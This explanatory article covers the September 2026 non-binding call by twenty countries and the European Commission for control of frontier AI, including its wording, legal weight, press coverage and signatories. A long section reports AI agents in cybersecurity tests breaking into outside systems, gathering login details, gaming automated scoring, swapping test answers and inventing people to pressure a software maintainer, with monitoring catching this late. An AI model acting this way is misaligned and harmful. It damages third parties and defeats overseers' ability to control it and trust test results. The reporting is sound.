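# The September 2026 call by twenty countries and the European Commission for control of frontier AI

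## What is the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI?

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call) is a legally non-binding joint statement by national leaders and the President of the European Commission about the risks of the most capable AI systems. Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, started it and published it on 21 September 2026 with the backing of leaders and ministers from twenty countries. The Call asks AI companies to test their models before release and let outsiders assess them, governments to share standards and incident reports, and United Nations members to look into creating an international institution for AI.

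The two initiators timed the Call for the start of high-level week, the days each September when heads of state and government speak at the UN General Assembly in New York. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) covered the Call as part of the opening news. Støre promised to press the matter during the week, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two days after the launch, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

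Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report on the diplomacy behind the call, described it as a "two-page paper". The English text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is about 240 words long, excluding the names. In the preamble, the leaders first credit AI with the potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. They are concerned because AI systems have recently got round the safeguards on tests and broken into real-world systems, and because leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outrun society's ability to manage it. They want stronger oversight, but "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The central statement, near the end of the preamble, is that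 AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

Three numbered requests follow, each to a different audience:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, meaning written rules for testing a model, judging its risks and deciding whether to go ahead. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
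3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification (checking by means other than trust that companies or states keep to a rule) and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of ability.

The requests are followed by 22 names and an invitation to leaders of other countries to add theirs. Some did, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language account, counted 26 countries by 25 September. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a Slovak report of 2 November, put the number at about 30.

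The requests take up fewer than ninety words and do not define "frontier AI model", "testing" or "evaluation".

### Frontier models and how people test them

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities through training on very large amounts of data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do different kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and helping plan a chemistry experiment. A program that only plays chess is not a frontier model, however well it plays.

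The other half of the definition changes over time, and a model that counted as frontier in 2024 is well behind now. Lawmakers need a threshold that stays fixed for a while, and they have tended to base it on the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. The Call contains no such figure, which avoided an argument over where to set it but leaves open which companies the Call addresses.

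In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. None of the twenty countries at the launch is home to a company at the very front. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, acknowledged on the day that the research frontier lies with a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK). He offered this as a reason for international action, but it is also a reason to doubt how much the signatories can do on their own.

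Testing a model means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and recording what it does. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a piece of software, or whether it could give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Others look at behaviour, such as whether the model keeps to the testers' limits when breaking them would finish the task faster. Behaviour matters more now that companies build agents. An agent pursues a goal by using software tools to carry out a series of operations, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions.

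Ability tests often run with some protections switched off, because when a model refuses a task, testers can't learn what it could do if somebody got past the refusal. Such tests can do harm outside the laboratory even before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests without some of the protections it uses in its released products. By the company's account, which Perspektif summarises, agents in those tests went beyond their permitted limits and gained access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the incident and found that the agents had been looking for ways to fool the automated scoring, which can make test results misleading.

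Companies do most of this testing themselves. Independent evaluation is assessment by people who do not work for, or answer to, the company that built the model. How much they can learn depends on what the company lets them see. An evaluator with only the public version can enter prompts and read the answers. One who can also use a version without safeguards and read the records of earlier tests can judge much better whether the company's conclusions are sound. The leaders ask for "sufficient access" but do not say how much that is.

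Some governments have set up AI security institutes, called AI safety institutes in several countries, to do this work themselves. These are public bodies whose technical staff test frontier models, sometimes before release, develop better testing methods and advise ministers on what they find. Britain founded the first in 2023. At first it had no power to forbid a release, and it gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the companies. Canada and Singapore, both signatories, have their own institutes. A country without one can look for a partner, and in November Norway agreed to work more closely with Britain on AI security, among other fields, under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Call does not mention these institutes by name, though they are an obvious source of the "trusted evaluation"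 that its second request would extend to every region.

### A political statement, and what would bind

The Call is a political statement in which leaders publish a common position under their names. It creates no legal duty for anyone and has no deadline, and the leaders provided neither a secretariat to follow up its requests nor a budget for one. Perspektif explained that the text is not a binding regulation that would bring the obligations into force by itself. The word "signatory" slightly overstates a leader's commitment, since the invitation at the foot of the page is for "endorsement" and no parliament has to approve anything before a leader joins. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's endorsement does not commit individual EU members, and Italy and Poland had still not joined on 25 September.

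The first request calls for "mandatory" testing, but the leaders address it to companies, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. Testing becomes mandatory in the ordinary sense only when a legislature with power over the company, or over a market where it sells, requires it by law.

On 3 September 2026, the main sponsors of what they consider the three strongest frontier AI laws in American states published their own appeal, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". Like the Call, their appeal is not binding, but the laws they sponsored are. California's law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for a violation.

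States make a treaty by negotiating a text and signing it. Many governments then need their parliament's consent before they can ratify it, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. A party that then breaks its promise violates international law, and the other parties can hold it responsible. The process usually takes years, and a state that stays out has no duties under the treaty. Zeff and colleagues likened the leaders' push to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic era. One of these, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections. For now the two efforts are similar only in ambition, since the Call is not a draft treaty and the leaders do not ask for negotiations on one.

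The UN's 193 members adopt General Assembly resolutions by vote or by consensus. A resolution is mostly a recommendation to states, no more enforceable than the Call, but the Assembly can use one to set up a UN body. It did this for AI in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts who assess the evidence on the technology's effects. A United Nations timeline traces the mandate for AI governance to two 2024 texts, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. The Call did not come out of that process. The leaders address its third request to UN member states, but they published the Call on government websites without a vote. A state that wants the Assembly to act on it has to propose a draft resolution.

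The Call probably most closely resembles the Bletchley Declaration, another political statement, which governments agreed in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The UK government listed France, India and Japan among the countries endorsing it, and the United States and China also backed it. In the passage that IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reproduced, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, and encouraged "context-appropriate transparency". The Call is firmer, because the leaders behind it want testing to be mandatory and evaluation to be independent, but neither the United States nor China has backed it.

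The call is not binding. On the evening of the launch, an interviewer asked Micaelsen what such an appeal changes. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that the minister partly conceded the point, but answered that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have. The document supports this modest claim but not much more. Leaders can join quickly, and their ministers can then cite a common wording in later negotiations. Whether the call has any effect depends on what those governments do afterwards.

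### Headlines that went further than the text

Much of the press coverage made the Call sound stronger than it is. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) said in its headline that the leaders sought a "UN-backed body". On the Swiss site Watson, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reported a demand for strict control, and the AFP report in The Jakarta Post said leaders urged "binding safety measures". Even the Wall Street Journal reported that Støre and Stubb had suggested creating "a global supervisory regime".

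The leaders ask states to *explore creating* an institution. States could do so in good faith and conclude that they do not want one, or that an existing body is enough. The functions the leaders list are also milder than "oversight" implies. An institution that can "enable verification" might only supply methods and a meeting place while others do the inspecting. Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, correctly reports in the body of the article that the call is to explore creating an institution, but changes this function to the power to "verify compliance".

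A fact box in the NRK report, credited to the Norwegian news agency NTB, changed the meaning more. In the Call, the institution would convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. In NTB's Norwegian version, it could summon states that cross the set limits, which sounds more like calling offenders to account.

Some of this reporting has a basis in the call itself. Its title includes the word "control", and the word "mandatory" in the first request probably explains AFP's "binding". Stubb also went beyond the wording that he and the other signatories had agreed. In the Finnish press release, he urged UN members to take action so that the world would have international institutions able to set standards, follow their verification and convene states. He did not mention "exploring", the weaker word in the agreed text. A journalist working from that quotation could reasonably expect a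 plan for a supervisory body.

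## Which events and warnings led up to it?

In the preamble, the leaders cited recent incidents and warnings without naming a company or a person. The incidents are easy to identify. Between 21 July and 9 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each published accounts of AI agents that had acted against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It is less clear which warnings the leaders meant, but the most prominent came from the heads and employees of the same companies in the weeks before the launch.

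### The incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attack had hit its systems. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that the models were its own, and added a week later that they had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other online services.

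OpenAI published the fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained "limited private data" and login details for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud service, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. The agents were mainly looking for the answers to the test.

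OpenAI's slow response was at least as worrying as the damage. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents getting unauthorised internet access. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident. It closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume, because the people in charge of the response had not understood what the agents were doing. Within a week agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. OpenAI called the affair a "warning shot". Booth judged that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, and that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

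OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without permission, the earliest in April. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude put harmful code online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. A security company lost login details as a result. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

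On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, described how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. The model had tried eight times to give up the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept it going. Anthropic's first search had missed this case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

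The September publication matters more for retracting Anthropic's July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In the July account, an outside partner's setup had left an internet connection open, Anthropic had told Claude that there was none, and Claude had apparently mistaken real companies for part of the game. Researchers tested this explanation by replaying the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with the record edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Another model, which had been credited in July with stopping once it realised that its target was real,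 kept attacking in most replays.

AISI's case differed in that the testers were a public body. On 28 July its security team noticed odd data transfers during a test and shut the test down within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert human.

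On 4 September, before the launch, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, where the agents had been swapping answers during a web research task. Muncaster reported that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. Outsiders had discovered this episode, so by then the public record no longer depended only on what the companies chose to publish.

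In the preamble, the leaders wrote of systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The Hugging Face break-in fits every part of that description. Anthropic's cases fit the second half better than the first, since a route to the internet was already open. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and saw none of them try to break out of the test environment. The description is a fair summary, but it omits that the break-ins happened in tests, with some of the usual protections switched off. This matters in practice because the leaders went on to ask for mandatory testing but wrote nothing about how to contain a test.

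### What came out after the launch

Several disclosures that now influence accounts of the Call were made too late to have openly shaped its text. On 26 September OpenAI confirmed that around the middle of the year its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates capital markets. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary published on 1 October, noted that Transluce, an independent lab, had found these intrusions and that OpenAI had missed them. The company also admitted a new intrusion on 20 September, the day before the launch.

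In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, one of the signatories, later revealed. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. So at least one signatory government had been sent word of an incident that the public did not yet know about, but it is unclear whether the message reached Albanese before he signed the Call. AISI's deeper inquiry into the behaviour of the models it had tested dates from 23 October, after the Call.

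### The calls to slow down

By mid-September the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, were publicly warning about their own industry, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a report by the news agency NTB dated 16 September. Støre said in the report that their warnings had led him to contact colleagues abroad. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen described the executives' message as a call to slow development, and reported that Altman had given Amodei his full support.

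The companies' written positions are more guarded than "slow down" suggests, and neither company promised to stop on its own. In its September assessment Anthropic supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", meaning that developers would slow down together and be able to check on one another. Its reasons were that tests could not yet reliably predict how a model would behave in real use, and that safety research needed time to catch up. In August OpenAI had spoken of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks.

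By 16 September, more than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow AI development, Digi.no reported. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, had posted on X that AI could wipe out all humans. Hubinger personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

Nobody can derive such a number from past cases, because there are none. It is a degree of belief, which people usually reach by breaking the disaster into steps and judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. To use invented figures, not Hubinger's, somebody might give 80 percent to the arrival within ten years of AI far more capable than people, 50 percent to such a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, 50 percent to a failure to stop it in time, and 50 percent to the result being extinction rather than a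 lesser catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 10 percent. If the last three figures are 30 percent each, the result drops to about 2 percent, and if they are 70 percent each, it rises to about 27 percent. None of these inputs would sound absurd to informed people, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact result.

The summer's incidents are relevant to the middle steps. Capable agents overstepped the limits of their tasks, and staff noticed late or misread what they saw. Most of the agents were still pursuing the task they had been given, often finding a test answer, but OpenAI found that some of those in the Hugging Face affair had stopped reasoning about their own task and had begun to collect access and login details for the group. People could still shut the agents down. The incidents provide no evidence about the last step. Hubinger's opinion is worth hearing because it comes from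 someone close to the work, but it is not a measurement.

The leaders did not rely on the estimate. They never mention extinction, and they cite the pace of development as a worry but do not ask for it to slow in any of their three requests. At the launch, Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and chose cooperation, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported. The executives' warnings therefore helped to justify a document that asks for less than the executives did.

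### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some people suspected from the start that the incidents were marketing. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether they were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. The full headline of Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* ended with the question "Real worry or marketing?"

The sceptics' argument is roughly that the public should discount the companies' warnings because the companies benefit from them. Calling a product dangerous also advertises it as powerful, which attracts money and customers. Alarm pushes governments to regulate, and since few people outside the companies understand the technology, the companies get to help write rules that suit them. Meanwhile, they lose nothing by calling for a slowdown as long as nobody has to slow down first.

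It is hard to deny that calling AI dangerous also advertises its power. Görgen points out that Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages in its share prospectus to risk factors, including existential risks to humanity, while seeking a valuation above two trillion dollars. But the prospectus is weak evidence of a sales pitch, because American securities rules require companies to disclose material risks, and a company that feared a catastrophe and did not say so would be in trouble with its investors.

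It is much less clear that the companies benefit overall. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the affair was costing OpenAI millions. A later Fortune report, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), covered the interruption to some of the company's training. A legal advocacy group has also sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. Admitting that its agents broke into somebody else's servers mostly makes a company look careless, even if general warnings about future AI may flatter it. Anyone who thinks the affair was a stunt also has to explain why Hugging Face raised the alarm first, why a British public body saw similar behaviour in its own tests, and why outsiders had to find the German wiki.

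The sceptics' case is strongest on who writes the rules, since companies can want regulation and also want to write it themselves. Before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States. Görgen adds that the three companies have been meeting since July to set up their own standards organisation, which would, among other things, define how companies report incidents. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare case, and days later left it out of a list of incidents released with its reporting rules.

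An executive's request for a joint slowdown doesn't show whether he is sincere, because sincere and cynical executives have much the same reason to make it, since stopping alone hands the lead to a rival. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced his own AI company that July. How the companies respond when a government offers to hold them to a slowdown would be better evidence. Røise (2026), in *Ber amerikanske myndigheter bremse utviklingen*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were still urging the American authorities to slow development before it was too late.

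Even if all the sceptics' premises were true, they would show only that the companies gain from being believed, not whether the companies are right. The events of the summer suggest that self-interest can also lead companies to understate problems. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was milder than its second, and OpenAI's list was incomplete. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, employees warned OpenAI's management months before the break-in that it was not monitoring new models properly during tests, and were told that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. A reader who distrusts the companies has as much reason to suspect them of hiding problems as of inventing them. Either suspicion supports the leaders' request for evaluators who are independent of the companies.

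## Who started the call, and who has signed it?

Støre and Stubb agreed at a dinner in the Finnish city of Rovaniemi to lead a joint appeal, which they published about a week later. At its launch on 21 September, the appeal had 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. France, Austria, Luxembourg and Romania joined within the next three days.

### A week of phone calls

The dinner was for European leaders and the topic was the Arctic, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), an NTB report from the day of the launch. That places the dinner around 14 September, when the AI executives were already warning about their own industry. So Støre probably had the appeal in mind when he gave NTB the interview that Digi.no carried on 16 September, but he said only that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response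 and was prepared to discuss AI at the UN the following week.

Støre told NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, the authorities would have stepped in. This is a good argument for treating the AI executives' warnings as a public matter. But the Norwegian government can step in at Kongsberg, the country's largest arms maker, because the state owns about half of the company and licenses its exports. It has no such power over Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceXAI, and Støre himself stressed that these are large American companies. A prime minister in that position can do little alone except call other leaders.

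He made many more calls in the following days, well beyond Europe, to collect as much support as possible during high-level week. One of the first people to agree may have been Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he had texted Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Zeff and colleagues reported, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French President, Emmanuel Macron, on St. Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland.

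Ten minutes is too short for several ministries to review a draft, so Carney was presumably agreeing to the idea, and to the person proposing it, more than to any exact wording. He also had his own plan for a global body, which may be why the idea needed so little explaining. In the preamble, the leaders "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies without naming any, which would suit a coalition whose members have separate plans.

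Less is known about Stubb's calls than about Støre's. The two agreed in Rovaniemi to front the appeal together, and Stubb's office published the text and a press release in Helsinki. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, a French report of 23 September, credited the declaration to Stubb's office alone. Norwegian coverage tended to put Støre first.

In the last days before the launch, Støre also spoke to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who, according to Støre, welcomed the plan. On Sunday 20 September, Støre flew to Canada to see Carney. The text appeared on Monday shortly before noon in New York (6 p.m. in Oslo), where the other leaders were gathering. Støre later spoke to the Wall Street Journal from Ottawa, after a day of meetings with Carney.

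Twenty governments had only a week to agree on the Call, which helps explain why it is short and defines no terms. Each definition would have given some ministry a reason to ask for more time. The lack of time also makes the first list of signatories a poor guide to who agreed with the text. Some governments missing on the Monday may have refused, but others may not have finished reading it or may not have been contacted.

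### What the two initiators said they wanted

Stubb argued that AI will change politics, the economy, security, science and what it is to be human, and that people should be in control as it does. His remark about competing, cooperating or slowing down comes from the Norwegian version of his statement. In his office's Finnish press release, the last choice is *vetäytyä* (to withdraw). He preferred cooperation in both versions.

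The difference matters because AI executives and workers had just been asking for a slowdown, so in the Norwegian version Stubb was rejecting a current proposal. Hardly anyone was proposing that countries withdraw from AI, and a leader who rejects withdrawal has not taken a position on how fast AI should be developed.

Støre, however, said in the same Finnish release that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. Taken literally, this means development should slow down if people are already losing control. The leaders left that condition out of their three requests, perhaps because including it would have meant fewer signatures.

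Støre's summary of the appeal also differed from the text. He told NTB that it essentially made two points. The first was that companies must take responsibility, with routines for internal control and inspection and a way to stop and give warning of dangerous developments. The second was that countries must cooperate on standards, openness and incident reports. But the leaders asked companies for *independent* evaluation, a stronger demand than internal inspection, and did not mention stopping. Støre's two points also left out the international institution, while Stubb described it in firmer terms than the agreed wording does.

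When NTB asked who would take the matter forward, Støre declined to say, adding that it might happen within the UN or more regionally. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which can supply power or serve as a weapon, and credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency with making the world safer. So he had a model in mind, but was not committed to the UN route the Call proposes. He also pointed out that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, was working on ideas under French leadership, and that an agreement there would include the United States.

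The NTB interviewer asked Støre how likely such a measure was to succeed when leaders like Donald Trump had rejected the need for more regulation. Støre replied that such challenges are never easy, but that one cannot begin by giving up. He accepted that progress depends heavily on the United States and China, and said there was deep unease there too about AI's destructive potential.

His digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, sounded less sure of himself that evening on NRK's news programme *Dagsnytt 18*. When the interviewer asked what an appeal changes, he began "Nei, det kan du si" (roughly, "well, you may ask"), then argued that governments have little choice but to try. He went on to call AI a fantastic technology that needs stronger regulation, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported.

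### The first list

The President of the Republic of Finland published the Call with these names, in this order:

| Signatory | Office | From an EU member state |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Gahr Støre | Prime Minister of Norway | No |
| Alexander Stubb | President of Finland | Yes |
| Petteri Orpo | Prime Minister of Finland | Yes |
| Anthony Albanese | Prime Minister of Australia | No |
| Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani | Foreign Minister of Bahrain | No |
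| Mark Carney | Prime Minister of Canada | No |
| Mette Frederiksen | Prime Minister of Denmark | Yes |
| Kristen Michal | Prime Minister of Estonia | Yes |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission | Signed for the Commission |
| Friedrich Merz | Federal Chancellor of Germany | Yes |
| Kristrún Frostadóttir | Prime Minister of Iceland | No |
| Micheál Martin | Prime Minister of Ireland | Yes |
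| Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | President of Kazakhstan | No |
| William Ruto | President of Kenya | No |
| Edgars Rinkēvičs | President of Latvia | Yes |
| Maia Sandu | President of Moldova | No |
| Rob Jetten | Prime Minister of the Netherlands | Yes |
| Lawrence Wong | Prime Minister of Singapore | No |
| Pedro Sánchez | Prime Minister of Spain | Yes |
| Cyril Ramaphosa | President of South Africa | No |
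| Hakan Fidan | Foreign Minister of Türkiye | No |
| Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Foreign Minister and Deputy Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates | No |

Finland's president and prime minister both signed because the constitution divides their responsibilities. The president leads foreign policy together with the government, while the government handles EU matters. Latvia and Moldova also divide power between a president and a prime minister, but only their presidents signed, and neither president runs the government that would have to carry out the requests.

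Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates took part through their foreign ministers. This makes no legal difference, because international law lets a foreign minister sign even a treaty for the state without special authorisation, just as a president or prime minister can. Politically it may be a slightly weaker signal, since a president who has not signed can more easily distance themselves from the call later. The ministers may also simply have been the ones available that week.

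### Twenty, 21 or 22 countries?

The call launched with 22 names, from twenty countries and the European Commission. Two of the names belong to Finland.

Most of the other figures in the press come from missing one or both of these adjustments. The headline of The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) gives 21, but the article's web address still gives 22, perhaps because an editor subtracted the Commission but not the second Finn. (The headline also leaves out North America, and so Canada.) Stanciuc likewise reported 21 countries "together with the European Commission". She was writing about the copy the Dutch government published on 22 September, and one more country could have joined overnight, but the same counting error is a simpler explanation. The Hindustan Times wrote "over 20 leaders", which is right however one counts.

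Even the Finnish press release is slightly imprecise. It refers to "22 leaders from 20 countries", which counts von der Leyen as a leader from one of the twenty, and it lists the Commission among the countries.

The confusion matters more for the later totals, because it makes the growth of the list hard to measure. By 24 September four new countries had joined, bringing the total to 24. A day later the Turkish outlet Perspektif counted 26 countries. Two more could have joined in between, but adding the four newcomers to the original 22 names also gives 26, so Perspektif may have counted names as countries, as others did at the launch. The Slovak figure of about 30 in early November is uncertain for the same reason. About six countries had joined since 24 September if that figure refers to countries, or about four if it refers to names.

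It is harder to confirm who has signed the Call because Norway, Finland and the Netherlands each published their own copy, and the leaders set up no secretariat to maintain a master list. One press report of 24 September left out Denmark and Bahrain, although both were among the original twenty. The omission is much more likely to be an error in the report than a sign that both withdrew, because a government withdrawing after three days would have made news.

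### France's three days of absence

France was the most surprising absence from the launch list, which included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland. Macron had been talking to Carney about AI regulation, his government had asked the Security Council to take up AI and security, and the Wall Street Journal described texts among the leaders of Canada, France and Norway as signs of an emerging alliance. Le Monde Informatique called the absence particularly visible and noted that Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, had not reacted to it. The publication also cautioned that not signing the call is not the same as opposing it.

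That caution was justified, as France was on the list by the next day. A policy objection seems unlikely to have caused the delay, since the wording did not change and France's own diplomacy had similar aims. More plausibly, the French government was busy with its own plans. It was leading the G7's work on AI and preparing for a Security Council meeting on 23 September, and it may have seen little reason to hurry to sign a Nordic text. Paperwork could also have caused the delay.

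France's signature made more difference than most. France is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and none of the other four (the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom) had signed. It is also home to Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. Mistral is not among the field's leaders, but no earlier signatory was home to a European company of comparable standing.

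Austria, Luxembourg and Romania drew much less attention. Like France, they belong to the EU, so all four newcomers known by name came from the region that was already best represented.

### Who is on the list and who is missing

| | 21 September | 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20 | 24 |
| EU members (of 27) | 8 | 12 |
| G7 countries (of 7) | 2 | 3 |
| G20 countries (of 19) | 5 | 6 |
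| Permanent members of the Security Council (of 5) | 0 | 1 |

Eleven of the original twenty countries are in Europe, or twelve with Türkiye, which lies partly in Asia. Four others are in Asia (Kazakhstan, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates) and two are in Africa (Kenya and South Africa). The other two are Canada and Australia. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or East Asia was among the twenty. Together, the twenty countries have roughly 490 million people, about 6 percent of the world's population.

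Zeff and colleagues described the push for controls as the work of "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers". That description fits the people who were texting each other better than it fits the list of signatories. Seven of the twenty countries are not Western by any usual definition, and several of those are not democracies. This breadth helps because the text is supposed to lead to something at the UN, where a purely Western proposal would meet suspicion from the start. But the countries added that week made the list more Western, and by 24 September, 15 of the 24 countries were European, not counting Türkiye.

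Even within Europe the pattern is uneven. Four of the five Nordic countries signed at the start. Sweden did not, possibly because its government was preoccupied after the general election on 13 September, about a day before the dinner. Estonia and Latvia signed without Lithuania. Italy and Poland had still not signed by 25 September. Only 12 of the EU's 27 members had signed in their own right.

Støre hoped that a G7 agreement would bring in the United States. By 24 September, Canada, Germany and France had signed the call, but Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had not. Since most of the G7 had not endorsed even a non-binding, one-page text, a G7 agreement was still a long way off.

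The signatories are better represented among second-tier AI companies than among the leading ones. Besides Mistral in France, there is Cohere in Canada, which sells language models to businesses, and the Emirates have a state-backed institute that develops the Falcon models. The Netherlands has ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Le Monde Informatique listed South Korea, Japan, India and the United Kingdom among the absentees. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips depend on, Japan supplies materials and equipment for chip factories, and India has one of the largest populations of AI users and software developers.

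Japan, India and Italy do sign statements of this kind. All three joined the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI from the February 2025 Paris summit, as did China, Brazil, Chile and Indonesia, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Japan and India had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

One difference is in what governments signed. In 2025 they promised, among other things, to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. They did not call for mandatory testing of models or raise the idea of a new institution that could enable verification, both of which are in the Call. A government worried about its relations with Washington, or about rules that might hold back its own developers, had more reason to hesitate over signing the Call.

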